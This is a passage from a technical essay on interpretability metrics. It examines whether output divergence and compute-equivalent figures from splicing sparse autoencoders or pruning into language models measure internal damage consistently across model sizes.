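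Nanda liked the idea but called it "a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough". This imprecision is the more serious problem, and it is worst for the strongest models. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula. They got a floor of 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.69 in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that the original fit had stopped too early. The difference hardly matters for a model with a loss of 3.0 nats, but for a model with a loss of 2.0 it reduces the reducible loss from 0.31 to 0.18. The next table shows the compute equivalent of the same 0.1-nat splice under each fit. The bottom row uses an older law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), which has no floor and an exponent of 0.057 on the whole loss.

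| Scaling law | Original loss 3.0 | Original loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 62% | 16% |
| Chinchilla, re-estimate | 63% | 9% |
| Kaplan, no floor | 56% | 42% |

Most of the contrast between weak and strong models disappears without a floor. There are good reasons to include one. Pearce and Song attribute Kaplan and colleagues' low exponent partly to the lack of a floor, along with the small size of the models and the exclusion of embedding parameters from the count, and they recommend a floor in future work. Still, much of the case for converting nats to compute depends on the floor, a constant that nobody observes directly.

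Researchers haven't settled the shape of the curve either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data, but a developer can follow that advice without knowing the floor. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one collection of training runs, it explained only slightly more of the variation in loss than Chinchilla's formula (99.8% against 99.5%), but its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third as large (0.47 against 1.48). So a close fit to existing models doesn't guarantee a good estimate for a much larger one. Interpolating between trained models avoids much of this problem, and a GPT-4 splice equivalent to 10% of the compute needs only a comparison with somewhat smaller models.

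Conmy also objected that the measure varies with where the SAE is inserted. Splicing one into an attention module raises the loss a little, splicing into an MLP raises it more, and splicing into the residual stream raises it most. The effect also depends on depth. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports a loss of about 3.3 for the unchanged model, 3.32 with an SAE at the start of the network, 3.45 at layer 8 and 3.57 at layer 11. If the reducible loss is 1.5 nats and $\gamma$ is 0.15, the compute equivalent falls from roughly 90% at the start to 53% at layer 8 and 33% at layer 11.

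Gao answered that any measure based on reconstruction has this property, because some parts of a model carry more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that one could always rescale the compute figure for each site. Gao's answer seems right. Anyone comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 has to splice at matching depths, whatever unit they use.

### Compute equivalents reported since 2024

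Few papers have used the measure. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the 10% figure for GPT-4 as its example of how much an SAE can degrade a model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) reports a new measurement, for a method that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. The method splits the weights into many simple subcomponents and a remainder, which is trained to have as little effect as possible. With the remainder removed and all the subcomponents active, the model had the same loss as the original model 82% of the way through its training.

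The paper sets this beside GPT-4's 10% and says its method compares favourably, but warns that comparisons are difficult because so few people report the measure. These two numbers are a poor basis for comparison. The weights belonged to a small language model, and on the illustrative curve a compute equivalent of 82% means that reducible loss rises by only 3%. At a reducible loss of 1.0, that is 0.03 nats. The same 0.03 nats in a model with a reducible loss of 0.2 would give a compute equivalent of 39%. The tests were also unequal, because the SAE had to describe each activation with a few of its features, while every subcomponent of the weights was active at once.

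Definitions of compute equivalent differ. Gao and colleagues ask how much compute a separate model would need to reach the same loss, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the original model's own training curve. The second method gives a higher figure because a model early in training already has all its parameters but has seen less text, so it has used more compute than necessary to reach its loss. With the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, a change that raises reducible loss by half has a compute equivalent of 10% against separately trained models and about 15% on the model's own curve. Using checkpoints from the middle of a run usually widens the gap, because much of the final improvement comes when developers lower the learning rate towards the end.

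### Does equal loss mean a comparable model?

Saying that a spliced GPT-4 is equivalent to a model trained with 10% of the compute assumes that two models with equal loss have comparable abilities. This holds in Michaud and colleagues' theory if both models learned their skills in the same fixed order. The number of skills a model has learned then determines its loss, so two models with the same loss have the same skills.

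Some evidence from trained models supports this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same data. Models with the same pre-training loss did about equally well on downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions, regardless of size. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2022) found that models with the same loss could still differ on downstream tasks, depending on their size, how long they were trained and the training algorithm. The two results are compatible if loss predicts ability well among models trained in a standard way and less well once the training procedure varies. Michaud and colleagues saw a hint of this in their artificial task, where they suspected that a network's random starting weights influenced which subtasks it learned.

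A spliced model departs much further from standard training than anything in these studies, because no training process produced it. It may not lose skills in the reverse of the order in which GPT-4 learned them. For example, it might keep many rare facts that a smaller model never learns but make errors on common words that a smaller model would avoid.

A model with a lower compute equivalent might also have lost no skills. For example, multiplying all of a model's scores by 0.8 just before the softmax would make it less confident than it should be, so its loss would rise, but every token would keep its rank and dividing by 0.8 would undo the change. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats and the reducible loss is 0.2, the formula gives a compute equivalent of 7%, even though every feature and circuit is intact. SAEs that shrink activations may have a milder version of this effect. Part of the 90%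 of training compute that GPT-4 appears to lose could reflect this kind of poor calibration, in which case the figure overstates the internal damage.

One could test the premise that a spliced model resembles a smaller one by recording losses token by token, as Michaud and colleagues did for Pythia. If the premise holds, the spliced model's loss should rise mostly on the tokens that the smaller model predicts badly. But even a perfect match on every token would concern only the two models' outputs.

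## The case that matching outputs leaves the internals undetermined

Different computations can produce the same predictions. Critics of output metrics therefore conclude that the divergence between two models' outputs can't measure internal damage in any unit, whether nats or training compute. Mathematical results let us infer a good deal about the vectors in a model's last layer when outputs are exactly equal, but perhaps almost nothing when they are only nearly equal.

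### When the outputs match exactly

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the observed distribution. Here the distribution is the model's next-token probabilities, and the quantity is the vector that the unembedding receives. Write $f(x)$ for that final vector in context $x$ and $g(y)$ for the unembedding's own vector for token $y$. The score of a token is the dot product of the two, so

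$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of this form, which include GPT-2. Suppose that a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities for every token in every context. Pick a reference token $y_0$ and subtract its log probability from that of another token $y$. The denominators cancel, which leaves

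$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

Every token gives one such equation. The final vector of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so 768 tokens are enough to solve for that vector if their difference vectors are linearly independent. The solution is $f(x) = A f'(x)$, with the same matrix $A$ for every context. If the final vectors also span all 768 dimensions, $A$ is invertible. These two requirements make up the diversity condition, which GPT-2 easily meets with its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

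So two models with identical outputs have the same final vectors up to an invertible linear map, and anything a researcher can read linearly from one model's vectors, they can also read linearly from the other's. The result is stronger for a splice because it doesn't change the unembedding. Then $g$ and $g'$ are the same, so $A$ is the identity and equal outputs imply equal final vectors.

### When the outputs almost match

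A changed model never matches the original exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the theorem no longer holds when the two models' outputs differ slightly, as measured by KL divergence. They prove this by constructing two models. In the first, all the token vectors have the same length $\rho$ and point in different directions, and each final vector lies closest to the vector of the token it predicts. They build the second by shuffling the token vectors, so that "cat", for example, takes the direction that "seven" had. They then turn each final vector to follow its token, keeping its length and its angle to that token's vector the same.

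Both models give the same score to the same top token, but that token's neighbours differ. If "dog" is next to "cat" in the first model, it is the second-ranked token whenever that model predicts "cat", whereas in the second model the second-ranked token might be "March".

While the token vectors are short, the runners-up have substantial probabilities and the KL divergence is large. Lengthening the vectors widens every gap between scores in proportion. If the top token leads its nearest rival by 1 at $\rho = 3$, it leads by 6 at $\rho = 18$, and the rival's probability drops from 37% of the top token's to 0.25%. Both models become almost certain of the same token, so the divergence vanishes. The final vectors haven't moved, and no linear map relates the two sets. A simulation of such a pair gave these figures:

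| Length of token vectors, ρ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A mean canonical correlation of 1 would imply that a linear map takes one set of final vectors to the other. The correlation stays at or below 0.001 while the KL divergence falls by a factor of almost 9,000. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, since pairs of models with dissimilar final vectors exist below any positive KL divergence.

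The construction requires models that are almost certain of every prediction, which isn't possible for natural language. Where several tokens are plausible, KL divergence penalises any change in their relative probabilities. "Cat" and "dog" compete in many contexts, so moving their vectors far apart would increase the divergence. KL divergence only loosely constrains the order of the thousands of tokens that are implausible in a given context. A larger model is closer to certainty on more tokens, so its outputs should constrain its final vectors less. This effect is limited, because the floor on the loss (about 1.8 nats in the re-estimated Chinchilla fit) means that even the best model stays uncertain about much of the text.

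### A distance that does constrain the last layer

The trouble comes from weighting each token by its probability, so one remedy is to drop the weights. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, which are the scores before the softmax, shifted to average zero in each context. With $u_i$ and $u'_i$ for the two models' logits, the squared logit distance is

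$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i \big(u_i(x) - u'_i(x)\big)^2$$

They prove that a small distance guarantees similar final vectors:

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where $m$ is the dimension of the final vector and $\mu_m$ is the variance of the logits along the direction that the model uses least. The guarantee is weak for a model that barely uses some of its dimensions.

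KL divergence gives a guarantee too, but only by way of the logit distance. If every token has a probability of at least $\tau$ in both models and in every context, with $\tau$ below 1/3, then

$$2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; d^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor on the right is smallest when $\tau$ takes its largest possible value, $1/k$ for a vocabulary of $k$ tokens. At that value, the factor is about 2.4 × 10⁷ for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and about 5.3 × 10⁷ for 100,277 tokens, the size usually given for GPT-4's vocabulary.

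The squared distance is a sum over the vocabulary, so a larger vocabulary raises it automatically. Per token, the factors are 469 and 530, only 13% apart, so they don't show that the problem is twice as bad in GPT-4. Vocabulary size also depends on the tokenizer, not on the size of the model. The smallest and largest versions of GPT-2 have the same vocabulary.

The smallest probability, $\tau$, matters far more. It could equal $1/k$ only if every token were equally likely, as in a model that had learned nothing. Suppose $\tau$ is $10^{-8}$ instead. At a divergence of 0.02 nats in GPT-2, the bound allows a typical logit to change by 232. But log probabilities between $\ln 10^{-8}$ and zero can't differ by more than 18.4, so the bound adds nothing. It helps only when the divergence is below $k\tau/4$, which here is 0.0001 nats. A stronger model probably gives nonsense tokens even lower probabilities,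 which lowers this threshold and weakens the guarantee. A weaker guarantee doesn't mean that any damage has occurred.

A better proof could not improve the dependence on $1/\tau$ by much. For example, one model might give a token a probability of two in a million while the other gives it one in a million, with a single alternative token having the remaining probability in each model. The rare token's log probability then differs by 0.69 between the models, but the KL divergence is about 0.0000004 nats.

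It is less clear whether such differences count as damage. Nielsen and colleagues concede that the order of the unlikely tokens may be noise, in which case the logit distance would be measuring noise as if it were structure. A behaviourist can fairly argue that how a model ranks these tokens explains little of its behaviour.

Canonical correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction. In one of their examples, the second model's final vectors are the first model's turned 45 degrees one way, and its token vectors are the first model's turned 45 degrees the other way. Each set correlates perfectly with its counterpart, yet the two models predict different labels. A splice that rotated every final vector and left the unembedding alone would do the same thing. Its damage curve would show a large divergence but no internal damage, because canonical correlation is unaffected by any linear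 change, including one that the unembedding cannot undo.

### Students trained on KL divergence and on logits

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a student network to copy the output probabilities of a teacher, usually by minimising KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained this way with students trained to match the teacher's logits. They used synthetic points in seven classes, the CIFAR-100 photographs, and SUB, a set of generated bird images. For each dataset, they trained five teachers, and five students of each kind per teacher. The logit-trained students in the table minimised the squared logit distance.

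| Dataset | Student trained on | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.580 |
| Synthetic points | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 49.3% | 0.763 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| SUB | Logits | 92% | 0.99 |

The bird images show what a low correlation can mean. Each image has a species label and an attribute, such as the colour of the crest. The SUB teachers learned both, and a linear classifier could recover the attribute from their final vectors 92% of the time. The students copied only the teachers' outputs for the species. A classifier recovered the attribute 6% of the time from the KL-trained students and 72% of the time from the logit-trained students, while guessing would be right 3% of the time. The two groups probably differ because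 the teachers' scores for the wrong species contained some information about the attribute, and KL divergence gives those scores almost no weight.

These results are strong evidence that KL divergence is a poor training target for preserving representations, but much weaker evidence that it is a poor measure of internal damage. Nielsen and colleagues remark that, on the synthetic points and on SUB, the logit-trained students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Ranking the students by measured divergence would therefore have put them in the right order on those two datasets. The remark leaves out CIFAR-100, which may be the one case where measured divergence and the preservation of representations conflict.

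### How far the theorems reach

A proof that such pairs of models exist doesn't show how often training produces them. The 2025 paper looked for a natural example by training an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with two-dimensional final vectors. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other it lay between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55, and the test losses were almost equal at 1.19 and 1.18. But the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions were quite different despite the similar losses. The example illustrates the danger of comparing losses, but it is little evidence about models with a small divergence.

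There is also evidence for convergence. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) cite work that found linearly similar representations after ordinary cross-entropy training, and they suggest that the early phase of training may help produce the similarity. If so, real networks are more alike than the theorems require.

The argument is also stronger for trained replacements than for compression, in small and large models alike. Rounding a model's weights moves each one only slightly, so it is hard to see how it could shuffle the token vectors. A component trained from scratch to match the output has far more freedom. The output-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues fit this pattern, with large errors in later layers despite an ordinary delta loss.

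The theorems also cover only the last layer. Extending them to earlier layers is an open problem, and networks with exactly equal outputs can still differ in those layers. For example, two networks can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, in different ways. One might first compute "at least one input is true" and "both are true", then answer yes if the first holds and the second doesn't. The other might compute "only the first is true" and "only the second is true", then answer yes if either holds. Their outputs agree on all four input combinations. But when exactly one input is true, the first network's intermediate values are the same whichever input it is, while the second network's differ, so no invertible map, linear or nonlinear, connects them. Larger models usually have more layers (GPT-2 small has 12 and GPT-3 has 96), so the theorems cover a smaller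 share of their layers.

Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons to classify points in a plane, using 20 random seeds for each width, and kept the networks with an accuracy above 90%. Wider networks learned more similar final vectors, and the similarity varied less from seed to seed. If language models behave the same way, two large models trained separately should have more similar final vectors than two small ones.

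The same experiment does not show whether a given output distance corresponds to the same internal similarity at every network size. The output distributions of the wider networks also moved closer together, according to a distance that Nielsen and colleagues designed for the purpose. Representations and outputs may therefore have grown more similar together, with the same relationship between them at every width. To show that size matters, an experiment would have to find more similar representations in wider networks *at the same output distance*. The final vectors also had two dimensions at every width, whereas those in language models usually get longer as the models grow.

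### What an average over text can hide

The earlier arithmetic example showed that a low average divergence can hide the loss of a skill, and some skills affect far fewer tokens than arithmetic does. Suppose a model can convert dates into the Hebrew calendar, and this ability affects one token in a million. A change to the model destroys the ability and adds 10 nats of divergence on each such token, so an answer the model was sure of now gets a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The average rises by only 0.00001 nats, so a tolerance of 0.02 nats would allow 2,000 such losses.

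Converting to training compute doesn't reveal the loss. On the illustrative curve used earlier, a model with a reducible loss of 0.2 nats has a compute equivalent of 99.97%.

In practice, the test would probably miss the loss. A splice-in test on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens has an 88% chance of containing no affected token. The test would need about 3 million tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one.

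This problem affects large models in particular, because a small model may have no abilities this rare to lose. It is worst with changes that tend to destroy rare abilities first, as inserting an SAE may.

The argument is also about averages rather than outputs in general. The same damage would be obvious on a set of prompts about the Hebrew calendar. But somebody has to think of testing the calendar, and nobody has a full list of what to test in a large model.

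### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even when a researcher can see every weight, the internals may not determine a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit that were consistent with the activations.

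They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then searching the network for places where it might be running. A place passed if changing a variable in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places that passed, including at least one for each algorithm.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. The network has only six hidden neurons, so the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and some may differ by little more than a redundant connection. But the two algorithms are different, and the standard tests could not distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues add that preferring the simplest circuit would not resolve the ambiguity in their experiments.

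The effect of size is harder to predict. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places in the network where an algorithm could fit rose from 8 to 3,700. When a network with three neurons per layer was trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A larger language model has more neurons but also learns more tasks, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. In a somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone. They warn that toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should have to show why.

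For the damage curve, this means that damage to a behaviour's mechanism may have no single value. Suppose two circuits each reproduce a behaviour, and a change breaks a neuron that belongs to only one of them. A researcher who had published the circuit with that neuron would report that the mechanism was gone, while a researcher who had published the other would report no damage. Both would be right, whether or not faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. This problem affects geometry and feature survival less, because a chosen similarity score or dictionary gives one number for any pair of models.

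Even if one counts all the circuits for a behaviour, a model's fragility depends on how one defines damage. Suppose that a change breaks each circuit with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. A small model with one circuit for the behaviour has a 10% chance of losing both the circuit and the behaviour. In a large model with five separate circuits for it, the chance that at least one breaks is 41%, and the chance that all five break is 0.001%. The large model is therefore more fragile if damage means that at least one circuit breaks, but far more robust if it means that all of them break.

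## How outputs respond to internal changes in small and large models

One way to test the three positions is to disturb models of different sizes in the same way and compare how far their outputs move. A tolerance of 0.02 nats allows a bigger disturbance, and probably more internal damage, in whichever model's output moves less. Researchers could match the disturbances by using an equal fraction of an activation's length, an equal share of the layers or an equal number of bits per weight, and the answer may depend on which they pick.

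### Regions where the output barely moves

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, moved activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small away from their original values in small steps. At first the output hardly changed. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested whether such plateaus depend on the size of the model. They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of each. Call these vectors $A$ and $B$. They then ran the first prompt again with $A$ replaced by a mixture of the two, and measured how far the final vector moved:

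$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

Here $F$ is the rest of the network, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If every step had the same effect, $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ would rise in a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, it rose that way for prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. Janiak and colleagues infer that the two activations lie in separate stable regions, within which the output changes little.

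They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the curve's maximum slope was greater in larger models. Untrained networks gave almost straight lines, and the jump sharpened during training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one.

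Suppose a small model's curve is a straight line, while a large model's stays below 5% until $\alpha$ reaches 0.3. When the output has moved 5% of the way to $B$, the activation has moved 5% of the way in the small model and 30% in the large one. Near the boundary, the large model's output is more sensitive than the small model's, and a slight further step moves it most of the way to $B$. So for disturbances too small to cross a boundary, the same output divergence probably corresponds to a larger activation displacement in a larger model.

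This conclusion is only probable because the curves show relative distances between final vectors, and converting them into nats would require further measurements. If the larger model's predictions for the two prompts are further apart, 5% of that distance may be a bigger change. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families but not in Gemma. That exception matters because many published SAE results come from Gemma models.

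Depth may account for part of the trend. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 study of the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. But Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so depth cannot explain any sharpening between those two. In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus vanished when the experimenters held the MLPs' outputs constant across the steps, but holding the attention modules' outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

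If later layers do flatten plateaus, the number of layers after a splice matters even when the relative depth is similar. Gao and colleagues spliced GPT-2 small three quarters of the way through, which left three layers after the splice. A splice five sixths of the way through a 96-layer model would leave 16. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed a small disturbance through whole layers and found that it grew quickly at first, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank again near the end. Displacement will therefore be larger in the middle layers than at the last layer.

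### Self-repair

A model can also keep its output fairly steady after losing a component altogether. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer often compensated for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They found the same effect, but it was partial and erratic, and on some prompts the later components overcorrected.

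Rescaling can cause some self-repair without any backup component. The model rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding, so if removing a head shortens the stream, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 6 higher than its rival's, and one head contributes 1 of that 6. Deleting the head cuts the lead to 5. If the deletion also shortens the stream by 10%, the rescaling raises the lead to 5.56, restoring more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

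Output divergence understates the damage from removing a head, in a model of any size, when later components restore what the head supplied (self-repair). The understatement may grow with scale because larger models have more heads and layers that could compensate, but finding self-repair at several sizes doesn't establish that trend. Measuring it would require removing heads with equal direct effects from several models in one family and comparing the share of the effect that later components restore. Self-repair is a reason to doubt any tolerance based on outputs, but without that comparison, researchers can't use it to convert a GPT-2 tolerance into one for a larger model.

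### Removed layers and rounded weights

How well a model tolerates the removal of whole layers appears to depend at least as much on its family as on its size, although larger models are often said to tolerate compression better. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues (2024) deleted blocks of consecutive layers and then briefly fine-tuned what was left. As they removed more layers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up at first and then fell sharply. The fall came after roughly half the layers were gone in Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and after about a fifth in Qwen models.

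Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor stand-in for output divergence, because it depends on the relative scores of a handful of answer tokens. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, show how much it can miss. They removed 8 attention modules or 8 MLPs from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without changing the rest of the network:

| Model | Average on multiple-choice tasks | Average on generation tasks | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
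|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| 8 attention modules removed | 69.8 | 13.2 | 36.2 |
| 8 MLPs removed | 64.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The model without 8 MLPs kept most of its multiple-choice accuracy but could no longer solve any GSM8K problems. A model that passes the kind of test Gromov and colleagues used may therefore still have a large output divergence. Their results don't show whether more deletions are possible in a larger model at the same divergence. Testing this would require measuring KL divergence after each deletion.

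Rounding weights has a clearer relation to size. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained several hundred models, rounded their weights after training, and fitted the resulting delta loss with

$$\Delta L = c\,\frac{D^{\,u}}{N^{\,v}}\,e^{-P/w}$$

where $N$ and $D$ are parameters and training tokens, as before, $P$ is the number of bits kept per weight, and $c$, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are positive constants. On the same amount of data, larger models lose less from rounding. Longer training makes a model of any size lose more. The fitted exponents $u$ and $v$ were close to each other, so what mostly matters is the number of training tokens per parameter.

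If both exponents are set to 0.5 for illustration, quadrupling the parameters halves the delta loss, quadrupling the data doubles it, and doing both leaves it unchanged. A series of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, like Chinchilla, would then all have about the same delta loss at a given number of bits. Developers now train many smaller models for far longer. Llama 3 8B was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, and the formula would give it around ten times the delta loss of a Chinchilla-style model of its size. These figures extend the formula well beyond its tested range, since the largest models Kumar and colleagues used to check it had 1.7 billion parameters.

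Whether a given output divergence corresponds to more rounding in a larger model therefore depends on how the models were trained. If both were trained on the same amount of data, it does, because the larger model needs coarser rounding to reach the same delta loss. If the larger model was trained on more tokens per parameter, the difference shrinks or reverses. This comparison covers only the size of the rounding error, and how many features survive it has to be measured separately.

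The effect of training length seems to conflict with Janiak and colleagues' finding that longer training flattened the regions around real activations, but both can be right because rounding disturbs every layer at every position, while the interpolation moved one vector at one layer. Where accumulated rounding error pushed an activation across a boundary between regions, a sharper boundary would also make the output more sensitive. No experiment has yet measured both effects in the same models.

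### Confident predictions

Even an identical change in a model's scores can produce very different divergences, depending on how confident the original prediction was. If a disturbance changes the score of token $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i$$

This is half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. If one token has nearly all the probability, the variance is close to zero for any small change. The approximation fails for larger changes. The next table gives exact values for a choice between two tokens when the leading token's score falls by 1 or by 10.

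| Original probability of the leading token | KL divergence after a fall of 1 (nats) | KL divergence after a fall of 10 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.120 | 4.31 |
| 90% | 0.059 | 6.70 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 5.30 |
| 99.9% | 0.0007 | 3.13 |

When a token's logit falls by 1 relative to the other token's, the divergence is 17 times as large at 50% confidence as at 99%. When it falls by 10, the other token becomes the likelier one in every row, and the divergence first rises with confidence and then drops.

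Larger models have lower loss, which equals average uncertainty in a well-calibrated model, so they are more confident on average. The same divergence should therefore correspond to larger score changes in larger models, as long as the changes are small. A disturbance might shift a confident model's scores by more because they are further apart, but in the two-token case this isn't enough to cancel the effect. If the gap between the scores shrinks by a tenth, the divergence is 0.0023 nats at 90% confidence and 0.0003 nats at 99.9%.

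KL divergence has been hard to interpret in practice when a model is confident. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. To test whether an answer came directly from the prompt, they blocked the answer's access to the prompt and measured the KL divergence between the answer's probabilities before and after. In a Gemma 3 model trained to repair faulty code, most answers had become nearly certain. The divergence varied strongly but in no consistent direction with the remaining uncertainty, while a gradient-based measure varied much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues suspect that large KL values partly reflect the instability of comparing sharply peaked distributions. The table's last column shows how a fixed change in scores could produce such a pattern.

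Jia and colleagues compared two models using a related measure, KL divergence. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B science questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, against 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Removing the reasoning should therefore have shifted Qwen3-8B's answers more, but KL divergence was higher for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The models differ in training as well as size, so this result is not evidence of a size trend, but it does show that KL divergence can rank models incorrectly.

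He et al. replaced one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a pruned version and compared the layer's output before and after. They used the angle between the two vectors to measure similarity for the hidden activations, the scores computed from them, and the probabilities. The activations and scores stayed very similar except at the first and last layers. The probabilities fluctuated much more. They conclude that the softmax amplifies small errors.

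Angles make the activations and scores look safer than they may be. For a small change $\Delta v$ to a vector $v$,

$$1 - \cos(v,\, v + \Delta v) \approx \frac{\|\Delta v_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|v\|^2}$$

where $\Delta v_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to $v$. A similarity of 0.99 sounds close to perfect, yet it allows a change 14% as long as the vector itself. If a typical score is 3, that changes it by about 0.4, and if a typical score is 10, by 1.4. The variance formula gives a divergence of roughly 0.1 nats in the first case and 1 nat in the second. Adding the same constant to every score can also push the similarity towards 1 without affecting any probability. So the softmax can shrink or magnify an error, depending on the scale of the scores and the confidence of the prediction. How this balance changes with size is unknown, since He and colleagues' analysis of the three stages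 centres on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

### The direction of a disturbance

Two errors of equal length can affect the output very differently. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE errors in the residual stream produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random errors, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

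When Gurnee applied errors at a single token, the SAE error still changed that token's prediction more than twice as much as a random error did. The gap therefore can't be explained only by SAE errors reinforcing one another across a text, which independent random errors wouldn't do. Shrinkage of the activations didn't explain it either. The gap varied widely from token to token. When he compared individual SAE errors with 500 random errors each, many had about the same effect as a random error, and others had a far larger one.

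One reader suggested that SAE errors may be concentrated on the directions that later layers use. A random error barely changes the quantities along those directions, because a random vector in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to any given direction. On average, the part of a random error along a given direction is the error's length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. If the error is a tenth as long as the activation, that part is about 0.36% of the activation's length in GPT-2 small and 0.09% in GPT-3. Random errors could therefore be a weaker baseline in wider models, and the ratio Gurnee measured might rise with model size even if SAEs got no worse. This assumes that the quantities later layers use don't shrink in the same proportion.

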